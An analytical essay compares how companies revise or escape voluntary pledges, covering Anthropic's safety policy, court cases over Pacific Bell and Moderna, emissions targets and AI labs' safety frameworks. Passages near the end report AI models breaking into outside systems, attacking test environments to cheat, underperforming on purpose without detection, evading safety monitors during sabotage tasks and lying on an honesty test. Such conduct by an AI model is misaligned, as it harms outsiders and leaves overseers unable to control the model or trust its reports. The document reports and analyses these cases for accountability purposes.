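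The reasoning is coherent, but the revision took effect on 8 July, and METR later raised doubts about whether Anthropic was still below the threshold with the models it had only a week after that. The threshold could still be met under the new wording, since Anthropic declared it met four months later on the basis of expected progress. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the day before this declaration, the company published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because either expected progress or a single model can meet the threshold.

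Some amendments are hard to classify as stronger or weaker. In version 3.0, the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help an expert team make something far worse than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the threshold has also covered weapons only comparable to COVID-19, but it has required a more capable model, able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

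On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive, still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He described the company's new measures as voluntary first steps that it hoped "to formalize over time". When Anthropic (2026) updated the policy's web page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still the current policy. That version allows Anthropic to hold models back whenever it likes but does not commit it to this pause, so the company could resume releases without amending its policy.

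### A promise of job security

The Supreme Court of California faced a similar problem in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000). In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell adopted an employment security policy for its managers. If a manager who met the company's expectations lost their job, Pacific Bell would offer retraining and another management position. It would maintain the policy as long as no change materially affected its business plan.

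In October 1991, Pacific Bell announced that it would end the policy the following April, because it wanted more flexibility to compete. Sixty former managers sued. The court had to decide whether an employer could withdraw such a policy even though the condition for ending it had not occurred.

The court held, by four votes to three, that Pacific Bell could end the policy. The majority accepted that the policy might be part of the managers' contracts, but treated it as a promise of indefinite length. An employer may end such a promise after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and does not take away benefits employees have already earned. Pacific Bell had kept the policy for more than five years and given several months' notice. The managers who stayed had accepted the new terms by continuing to work.

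Chief Justice George and two other judges dissented. They argued that Pacific Bell had chosen how long its promise would last, and that ordinary contract law should bind it until the condition occurred. The majority's rule made the stated condition almost irrelevant, since the company could withdraw the policy whether or not its business plan had suffered.

The dissent fits Anthropic's case well, because version 2 also stated when the company might lower its safeguards. But a court would have less reason to hold Anthropic to that wording, because the managers had worked in return for Pacific Bell's promise, while the public gave Anthropic nothing comparable. Anthropic had also warned from the start that it would revise the policy.

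Even the majority's more lenient rule would have required more than Anthropic did. The promise to pause had lasted almost two and a half years, probably a reasonable time in a fast-moving industry. But version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, so nobody who relied on the old promise had time to respond.

The majority also thought nobody could reasonably measure the condition in Pacific Bell's policy, so it was too vague to fix how long the promise would last. If a pledge has a vague exception, the company can therefore argue that the pledge has no definite end and may be withdrawn at any time, as well as interpret the exception generously. The argument for withdrawal would be much harder to make if the pledge lasted until a named outside body confirmed a specific event.

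### What could limit an amendment

A company has good reasons to keep some freedom to amend its pledge. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were mostly chatbots, and rules written for them would not suit systems that carry out long tasks alone. The revisions also included improvements, such as the Trust's new power over outside reviews. A limit on amendments is meant to stop a company from rewriting its pledge to escape a duty that is about to become burdensome.

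A notice period would limit a company's ability to escape its pledge by rewriting it. Suppose a company finds in March that a model has crossed a threshold and that the safeguards are not ready. If it can amend its pledge immediately, it can release the model in March and still claim to have kept its word. If a weaker pledge takes effect only after 90 days, the company has to wait until June, invoke an exception or openly break the pledge. Employees, customers and governments could use the time to object. In a real emergency, the company would not have to wait, because the exception would apply. The current RSP has no notice period. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect.

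Notice is less useful if the company sees a threshold coming, since it can announce the change early enough for the 90 days to run out. The pledge could therefore also keep the old rules in force for any model that was in training, or close to a threshold, when the company proposed the change. This resembles the protection of earned benefits in *Asmus*. Under such a rule, which the RSP lacks, Anthropic would still have had to make an affirmative case if Opus 4.6 had later turned out to meet the entry-level researcher threshold, even though the company removed that threshold in February 2026. Anthropic could object that it would have to run several sets of rules at once and argue about which models were "close". It could reduce the second problem by treating a model as close whenever it could not confidently rule out that the model met the threshold, which is wording Anthropic has used.

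Requiring outside approval would be a stronger limit. World Trade Organization members that want to raise a tariff ceiling permanently normally have to negotiate with the countries most affected and offer compensation, so a permanent increase requires more than a temporary safeguard does. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, so no outsider has to agree. The Trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers but has no veto over the policy they apply. A veto limited to changes that weaken the pledge would leave the company free to improve the policy quickly, but someone would have to decide whether changes like the one to the weapons threshold weaken it. The Trust could make that decision as well as hold the veto.

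In the RSP, Anthropic promises to record every change in a public log. It also publishes marked-up comparisons for several versions, including all four that followed version 3.0, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. But the record is least detailed for the largest change. The log describes version 2.0 in more than a page, and version 3.0 in two sentences that call it "a comprehensive rewrite" and refer readers to a separate explanation. In May 2026, the policy's web page had no marked-up comparison for version 3.0, so readers had to compare the two texts themselves to find the missing promises.

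Anthropic has stricter standards for changing its roadmap of safety goals, which it does not regard as hard commitments. It says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious just because it cannot achieve it. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the original wording and target date of each goal that Anthropic has completed or substantially changed. For example, Anthropic set a goal to find weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty programme combined, and completed it in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target. Anthropic could apply the same two rules to the RSP, where weakening a promise matters more.

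## How have firms outside AI used the exceptions in their public pledges?

Like Anthropic, the drug companies Moderna and AstraZeneca each changed a pledge without using the exception in it. They made their pledges during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the pledges were meant to last as long as the pandemic did. Both companies changed them before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the global emergency over, and Moderna's change led to lawsuits in which judges had to interpret its pledge.

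### Moderna's patent pledge

On 8 October 2020, before regulators in Europe or the United States had authorised any COVID-19 vaccine, Moderna (2020) announced that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against other makers of COVID-19 vaccines. It also offered to license the patents for use afterwards. The promise would end with the pandemic, but Moderna did not define when the pandemic would be over or say who would declare it.

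On 7 March 2022, Moderna (2022) published what it called an update to its pledge. It promised never to enforce the patents against companies making vaccines solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries, which was more generous than the original pledge. In all other countries, it expected manufacturers to respect its patents and offered them licences on commercial terms, because vaccine supply there was "no longer a barrier to access". Moderna did not say that the pandemic had ended, so it amended the pledge without using the written exception.

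That August, Moderna sued Pfizer and BioNTech, the makers of the rival vaccine Comirnaty. *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer* (Klos, 2025) reports that Moderna wanted damages for sales after 8 March 2022 and did not seek to take Comirnaty off the market. It claimed nothing for the seventeen months before the update, but reserved the right to argue that its rivals had gained a head start during that time.

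The High Court of Justice in London ruled on Moderna's pledge in *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024). Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the pledge had protected them until 5 May 2023, when the WHO declared the emergency over. Moderna argued that the pledge had never covered them, since they were already developing their own vaccine when it was made. The judge rejected Moderna's argument because the pledge applied to anyone making vaccines against the pandemic, and its text acknowledged that other vaccines in development might use Moderna's technology.

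Moderna also argued that the pandemic ended in each country as vaccines became plentiful there, and that it was over in the UK by July 2021, when clinics were throwing away spare doses. The judge thought a reasonable reader would find this a contradiction in terms, because a pandemic affects the whole world. Moreover, nobody knew in October 2020 how well the vaccines would work or how many people would take them, so a reader would not have assumed that a good supply meant the end of the pandemic.

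The judge preferred the WHO date to Moderna's test, but he did not think the pledge had set that date either. The pledge gave no method for working out when the pandemic ended. A manufacturer selling large quantities every day would have needed to know exactly when its protection stopped.

### The paragraph that ended the pledge

Moderna won because of the last paragraph of its 2020 statement. A 1995 American law protects companies from some shareholder lawsuits over predictions that turn out wrong, if they label the predictions "forward-looking statements" and add suitable warnings. Moderna's warning expressly covered its position on enforcing patents. In it, the company called such statements "neither promises nor guarantees" and said they reflected its expectations only on the day it published them.

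The judge accepted that this was largely boilerplate, but held that a reasonable reader would not ignore it and would conclude that Moderna could change its mind even while the pandemic continued. Whether the pandemic had ended by March 2022 therefore did not matter. As with Pacific Bell's job security policy, the company's general freedom to withdraw made the stated condition almost irrelevant.

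Pfizer and BioNTech objected that if Moderna could withdraw its pledge at any time, the pledge would not have removed any barrier to making vaccines, because manufacturers would still have feared a lawsuit after spending large sums. The judge answered that the pledge was still useful because manufacturers could learn from it that Moderna would probably agree to a binding contract if they asked for one.

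The pledge had legal force while it lasted. Under British patent law, a company does not infringe a patent if the owner consents, and the judge found that Pfizer and BioNTech had Moderna's consent from 8 October 2020 to 7 March 2022. But the pledge was not a contract, because Moderna had made no offer and its rivals had neither accepted one nor given anything in return. Moderna could therefore withdraw its consent without notice.

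Pfizer and BioNTech also admitted that they had not relied on the pledge. The judge found that under American law, a party that has waived a right can take back the waiver only until the other side has materially changed its position in reliance on it. A company that had built a factory because of the pledge might therefore have had a stronger case, at least in an American court.

According to BioNTech's *Quarterly Report for the three months ended March 31, 2026* (2026), no party tried to appeal the ruling on the pledge. The Global Legal Post's *Covid-19 vaccine battle between Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech heats up* reports that a court in Düsseldorf reached the same conclusion about the March 2022 statement. So far, Moderna has gained little from its freedom to sue. By the end of March 2026, it had not enforced either judgment. A Dutch court and an American patent tribunal had also found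 the patents they examined invalid, although Moderna had appealed.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate* (2024) describes this kind of warning as routine in the press releases of American public companies. Many other corporate pledges may therefore be as easy to withdraw as Moderna's. An AI company listed on an American stock exchange could add the same paragraph to a safety pledge, and readers who checked only the main text for exceptions would miss the most important one.

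### AstraZeneca and the end of the pandemic

AstraZeneca promised to supply the vaccine it developed with the University of Oxford "at no profit for the duration of the pandemic" (quoted in Science Chronicle, 2021). Like Moderna, it did not say publicly how it would decide when the pandemic was over.

AstraZeneca pledged not to profit from its COVID-19 vaccine during the pandemic. In October 2020, the *Financial Times* reported on a memorandum between the company and Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health organisation. According to Business Recorder's summary of that report, *AstraZeneca could profit from COVID-19 vaccine as early as July*, the "Pandemic Period" would end on 1 July 2021 unless AstraZeneca, "acting in good faith", considered that the pandemic was not over. The company was therefore the judge of its own exception, and the default favoured it.

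AstraZeneca did not declare the pandemic over that July, but on 12 November 2021 it announced that it would begin to take profits from its Covid vaccine. Its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said the company had consulted experts and concluded that the disease was entering an "endemic phase", according to The Irish Times' *AstraZeneca to take profits from Covid vaccine sales*. Most of the doses it delivered that quarter were still non-profit because existing contracts stayed in force. Fortune (2021) reported that for-profit sales would start in earnest in 2022 and that low-income countries would continue to pay only cost price.

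Soriot said the change was in line with the company's original plan, but BNN Bloomberg (2021) pointed out that cases were rising in many countries. Two weeks later the WHO named the Omicron variant, which caused record numbers of infections. Oxfam accused AstraZeneca of breaking its promise while 98 percent of people in the poorest countries were not fully vaccinated. Oxfam also said the company had promised never to profit from the vaccine in any low- or middle-income country, a much larger group than low-income countries alone.

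In AstraZeneca's favour, it waited four months longer than the memorandum required, announced the change and gave a reason. But its public promise did not use "endemic phase" as the test, and a disease can be settling into a regular pattern in some countries while it is still a pandemic. The company could also decide that the promise had ended without anyone outside it having to agree.

Outsiders could not easily tell whether AstraZeneca was keeping its promise to sell its vaccine at cost. The MSF Access Campaign, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, called it "an empty promise" unless people could check it against data, and said the company could in fact add a 20 percent profit. Without knowing what a vaccine costs to make, outsiders cannot be sure when a company stops selling it at cost.

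If both companies had tied their promises to the end of the WHO's emergency, Moderna would have remained bound for another fourteen months and AstraZeneca for almost eighteen. They would not have had to interpret the word "pandemic", and they could not have influenced the date. But a trigger that an outside body declares can also keep a promise in force after it stops being useful. By the summer of 2021, Moderna's patents were hardly preventing anyone in Britain from getting a vaccine. The companies could have dealt with this by making different promises for rich and poor countries from the start, as both eventually did.

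### Emissions targets that disappeared

The two vaccine promises are well documented because people disputed them. Pfizer and BioNTech faced a claim for damages, and a newspaper obtained AstraZeneca's memorandum. A company that quietly kept or dropped a similar promise would have left much less of a record. These cases therefore show how a company can get out of a pledge, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

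Climate targets are better evidence on frequency because researchers can start with a large group of pledges and look for the outcome of each. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Lu, Kim and Jiang, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) does this for 1,041 companies that had set emissions targets for 2020 and reported them to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data.

| Outcome of the 2020 target | Companies | Share of sample | Press coverage of the outcome |
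|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 61% | 14 articles |
| Missed | 88 | 8% | Coverage of 3 companies |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% | None found |

The researchers counted a target as having disappeared if they could find no information about its outcome in 2020 or later. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair. In 2017 the airline said it would cut its carbon emissions intensity by about 17 percent from 2013 levels by 2020. In 2020, its financial statements did not mention this target, and it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

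The researchers could estimate outcomes for 117 of the companies whose targets disappeared, because those companies had promised to reduce their total emissions. They estimated that about 63 percent of the 117 missed their targets. If the same was true of all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, roughly 28 percent of the whole sample missed their targets, whereas only 12 percent of the companies that reported an outcome admitted to a miss. The 28 percent figure is rough, since companies with other kinds of target may have done better or worse.

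Even the 88 companies that reported a miss to CDP said little about it elsewhere. Lu and her co-authors found sustainability reports for 78 of them. Only 26 of those reports acknowledged the miss, and only 16 used plain words such as "missing". None of the 88 companies issued a press release about it. On average, they saw no significant fall in their share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings, and no significant rise in shareholder proposals. Yet companies had received favourable press and better ratings when they announced new targets.

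Admitting a failure may have hurt companies more than hiding it would have. According to Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets*, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear attracted negative press after openly acknowledging that they had missed their targets. Shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz then fell relative to the market, and shareholders later submitted environmental proposals to both companies. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the two share prices may have fallen for other reasons.

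The worked example of a company deciding whether to keep its pledge has a weakness, because it leaves out the option of breaking the pledge silently. The company loses 2 by complying in ordinary times, 4 by invoking its exception and 6 by openly breaking its promise. If it breaks the promise silently, it loses 6 only if somebody notices. If the press notices silent lapses as rarely as it covered missed emissions targets, in 3 cases out of 88, the company loses an average of only 0.2 by staying silent, so it will never comply or invoke the exception. In ordinary times, complying is better than staying silent only if the chance of being noticed is above one in three.

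The vaccine companies could not have relied on going unnoticed. Newspapers covered both announcements immediately, and Moderna could hardly have sued its rivals in secret. But vaccine makers attracted worldwide attention, while few people follow an airline's emissions intensity. The difference in coverage probably had as much to do with the subject as with how openly the companies behaved.

The emissions targets also show that a deadline alone does not make a promise reliable. Each target had a deadline, unlike the two vaccine companies' public promises, but nobody was obliged to announce the result when the deadline arrived. Lu and her co-authors suggest fixed dates for reporting emissions, like those for company earnings, so that journalists and investors know when to look.

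A company that drops a target without explanation also keeps others from learning why it fell short. Lu told Trellis that a company that missed its target because governments had not supported a particular technology could say so when explaining the miss. Similarly, if an AI company quietly stopped applying a safeguard because it did not work, others would not learn about the problem.

Most of these companies reported that they had met their targets, so promises without penalties may still have value. But some targets were probably easy to meet. Richard Heede, who directs the Climate Accountability Institute, described such commitments to Columbia News Service as "often modest", and the pandemic reduced many companies' emissions in the target year. The study therefore does not show how many companies would have kept a promise that had become expensive.

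### Banks and asset managers leave their climate alliances

Financial companies made joint climate pledges that contained a condition. Members of the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, founded in December 2020, and the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, founded in April 2021, pledged to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, in the expectation that governments would keep their own promises under the Paris climate agreement. The commitments did not specify what a member could do if governments failed, so it is doubtful whether the condition was an exception, but it gave members an obvious argument for leaving.

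The members that left the banking alliance mostly did not use its exception. The six largest American banks withdrew between early December 2024 and early January 2025, after Donald Trump had won the presidential election but before he took office and ordered the country's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. The banks could have said that they no longer expected the American government to do its part, but those that gave an explanation mostly said they would pursue their climate work independently.

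BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left the asset managers' group on 9 January 2025. It told clients that its membership had caused confusion about its practices and led to legal inquiries from public officials. Texas and ten other states had sued BlackRock and two competitors the previous November, accusing them of conspiring to reduce coal production. The group suspended its activities four days after BlackRock left. In late 2025 the group announced that it would relaunch in January 2026 with a looser commitment that omitted the 2050 date.

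In April 2025 the banking alliance tried to keep its members by no longer requiring them to align their lending with a 1.5°C limit on global warming. HSBC still left in July, and Barclays followed in August, explaining that most of the global banks had left and that the alliance no longer had enough members to support its work. Barclays was in effect relying on an unwritten competitor exception. The remaining members voted to end the alliance as a membership organisation, and it closed in October.

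Because members could resign whenever they liked, they had little reason to argue that governments had failed. Citing the condition would have meant saying which governments had broken which promises, and the American banks would have had to criticise an incoming administration they did not want to offend. An unrestricted right to resign makes an exception redundant, as an unrestricted right to amend does.

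Several banks that left the alliance said they were keeping their own emissions targets, so what they immediately gave up was shared standards and a group that could compare its members' progress. Wells Fargo, however, dropped its 2030 targets for cutting the emissions it financed and its goal of reaching net zero by 2050. It did so in February 2025, two months after leaving the alliance.

Wells Fargo came closest to invoking a written condition. It said it had always made clear that its targets depended on factors outside its control, such as public policy and consumer behaviour, and that many of the necessary conditions had not been met. This explanation was too general to test properly, because the bank did not say how far each condition had fallen short or why it had to abandon the targets instead of postponing them. But unlike the companies whose 2020 targets disappeared, Wells Fargo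 admitted it was giving up a promise and gave a reason that critics could dispute.

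## How have AI companies used their exceptions?

In the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, an AI company with a burdensome pledge either read it narrowly, decided that it did not cover a particular model, rewrote it or accepted a delay. None of these companies publicly invoked a written competitor exception. AI companies have rarely gone as far as Wells Fargo did when it cited the conditions attached to its climate targets.

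OpenAI's exception is the easiest to check, because the company must publicly acknowledge using it. OpenAI had the most reason to use it in September 2026, when it released Astra, a model that needed stronger safeguards than any before it. In its three posts about Astra that August and September, OpenAI justified its safeguards by what the model could do and did not cite a rival's weaker protections. Anthropic also had an exception until February 2026, but never used it before dropping its general promise to pause, a change that Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* called striking. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes disputes that the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has had with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. None of the four companies defended itself by invoking such an exception.

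These sources cannot rule out undisclosed use of the exceptions. Google can take rivals' weaker safeguards into account without announcing it, and OpenAI can weigh the risk from rivals' models without using its exception, so outsiders would probably not know if either company had done so.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but it treated the model this way as a precaution and said it was "activating the associated safeguards".

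OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes some of the company's safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials. Automated monitors also looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker hacking skills. Both measures protect mainly against people who misuse the model.

The dispute was about a different danger, that a model might act against its developer's intentions. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. It accused the company of breaking a California law that requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

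OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it had both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without supervision. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model. Gallagher notes that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

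Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards are required only if the model also has long-range autonomy, and OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for that. If OpenAI must first show that a model has this autonomy, the safeguards may never be required. OpenAI had taken the opposite approach when classifying the model's hacking ability, treating it as High without proof. Had it treated autonomy the same way, the lack of a good test would have been a reason to apply the safeguards.

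To its credit, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, which gave critics something to challenge. But it clarified the rule only when it released the model, so nobody could object to the new reading before the company relied on it. OpenAI had written the framework alone ten months earlier and could have clarified the rule at any time.

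In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. OpenAI later said that the break-in had happened during a hacking test, and that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. The incident shows that a model can harm outsiders before its release, while it is running without the protections that customers' versions have, but it does not settle what the framework required in February.

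### Models that companies placed outside their rules

xAI published a full safety framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had set itself. The framework had an unusually clear limit. As Gallagher describes it, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs when they have a reason to lie. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

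xAI may have been right that a test of honesty in conversation is a poor guide to a model that mostly writes programs. But Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. A model that misreports what it changed in a program can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. xAI still needed another way to show that its model was honest enough to deploy. A limit on scope is also easier to trust if a company announces it before it has a model that exceeds the threshold.

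xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a score by about three points in either direction, so a result of 49 percent would not show that the model's true rate was below 50. A number removes the vagueness of a word like "material", but the company still chooses where to set it, which models it covers and how much margin to leave.

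Google's dispute was about a vaguer term in its framework, which promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

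When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations, a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. The spokesperson later said Google had also run further safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model, and that users had therefore had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

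The first of Google's two defences is that it owed no new evaluation because the underlying model had not changed. But its promise depends on how much performance improves, and the score on this puzzle test had more than doubled. Google could argue that solving puzzles is weak evidence of whether a model can help with weapons, but it would then have to explain why its promise refers to performance rather than danger.

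The second defence is better. Google may have kept its promise if it evaluated the update before release, because a promise to evaluate a model is not necessarily a promise to publish the results. Outsiders would need to see the evaluations and their dates to know whether Google did this.

### OpenAI delays Astra

In the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. It used the time to isolate its training systems, restrict their network access and monitor them more closely.

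On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's 2025 framework had only a provisional rule for this level, which required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI let some work on Astra continue and paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a significant number of research projects were still on hold.

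OpenAI also held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra. These used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. On 28 August the company restarted the large run it had paused, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released the model two days later.

Whether this satisfied the framework depends on when the duty to halt began. On a lenient reading, the duty applied only once a model had reached the Critical level. By the time OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, it had set out the safeguards it thought the level required. These had to prevent criminals from using Astra to develop serious attacks, and to quickly detect and contain the model if it took harmful actions without permission.

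On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped work on Astra on 7 August until it had specified a Critical standard, and a partial pause was not enough. Tests rarely prove that a model has crossed a threshold, so a company that waits for proof may act too late. In February, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence. OpenAI set out its safeguards for Astra in blog posts while it was still rewriting the framework. It therefore wrote the standard, applied it and judged the result within four weeks of its first warning.

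OpenAI published evidence for its judgment. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added automated filters and restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

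The company also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. In the test, a model faces very hard tasks and could cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. This matters because OpenAI relied partly on such monitors to contain the model. OpenAI said that its main protection was a well-aligned model, with monitoring as an additional layer, and that Astra had evaded monitors mostly when instructed to.

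The delay shows that a company may give up weeks of work when a model reaches a threshold. It is weaker evidence that the framework caused the restraint, because the two-week pause followed an embarrassing break-in that had already brought public scrutiny. OpenAI might have tightened its security without any pledge.

### Did Anthropic have a duty to delay?

Anthropic faced a similar question in November 2026, after it declared, based on its expectations, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner explains that an expected doubling in the pace of progress meets the threshold only if AI, rather than extra staff or computing power, is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

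A good reason to count expectations is that test results show how fast research was going when the company built the models, which may have been months earlier. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already happened. A company that waited for clear results could find that it should have acted six months earlier.

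But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. METR, which had seen confidential data, listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share. The measured evidence put acceleration close to the threshold. METR calculated that the figures in Anthropic's private August report implied a 1.97-fold speed-up in progress. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

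Anthropic's duty to delay applies only if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and also has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The November announcement largely meets the first condition, although Anthropic could still argue that it expected such a model but was not yet about to have it.

The second requirement is much harder to meet. Anthropic would need to know what unreleased models its competitors had and how quickly AI was speeding up their research. It probably knew neither. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He was explaining why a short delay is a large sacrifice, but such small gaps also make it difficult to claim clear evidence of a long lead.

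The duty therefore probably did not apply, although Anthropic's public statements do not confirm this. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and that more reports would follow. Readers could not tell whether Anthropic had examined its competitors and found the evidence too weak, or had not yet considered the question.

Anthropic's policy requires a delay only when there is clear evidence that the company has a lead, and this standard of proof makes a large difference. Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 70 percent chance that no competitor would have a comparable model within six months. It could go ahead under the current standard, but would have to delay if the duty applied whenever a lead was more likely than not. Anthropic also gains nothing by investigating whether it has a lead, since stronger evidence of one could only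 create a duty to delay.

Anthropic's other duty to delay, which requires it to match careful competitors, probably did not apply either. That duty applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor close to such a model could make a strong safety argument. OpenAI's disclosure that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors would make that hard to show.

The remaining measures are those Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do. They include recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for security threats from employees and AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned.

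### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic had held models back before. In October, Amodei said the company had withheld its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). In August, Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release. It still used the model heavily for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Withholding a model from the public reduces misuse but does not stop the model from speeding up the company's research.

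In his November essay, Amodei described four measures, which news reports sometimes ran together.

| Measure | How long it lasts | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers; no date given | Use of existing models, and possibly limited releases |
| Restricted internal use of one frontier model | While Anthropic tests it and strengthens its controls | Limited internal use |
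| Later pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research and development |
| A wait before a new frontier model helps to improve future ones | 14 days, as an experiment | Other uses of the model |

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, by six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. It may postpone pretraining again if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Its release pause lasts "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", the automated systems that detect harmful use. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) mistakenly gives six weeks as the length of the release delay.

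Under the literal wording, a small improvement would be enough to end the release pause. Amodei clearly meant more, because he wrote that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. But he did not define that standard in the passage or name anyone outside Anthropic who would decide when the company had met it. The word "general" would also let Anthropic give a new model to selected organisations during the pause.

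The pretraining delay explicitly leaves out smaller-scale research. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei says this research has continued and will let Anthropic recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time. As reported, none of the four measures has a competitor exception, and Anthropic does not need one because it can end the measures when it likes.

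Amodei presented the pretraining delay as proactive. He said it did not follow a security incident or a credible concern about one, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He also did not present it as required by company policy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models.

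Anthropic took on other burdens too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic also gave the evaluators METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to what its employees had.

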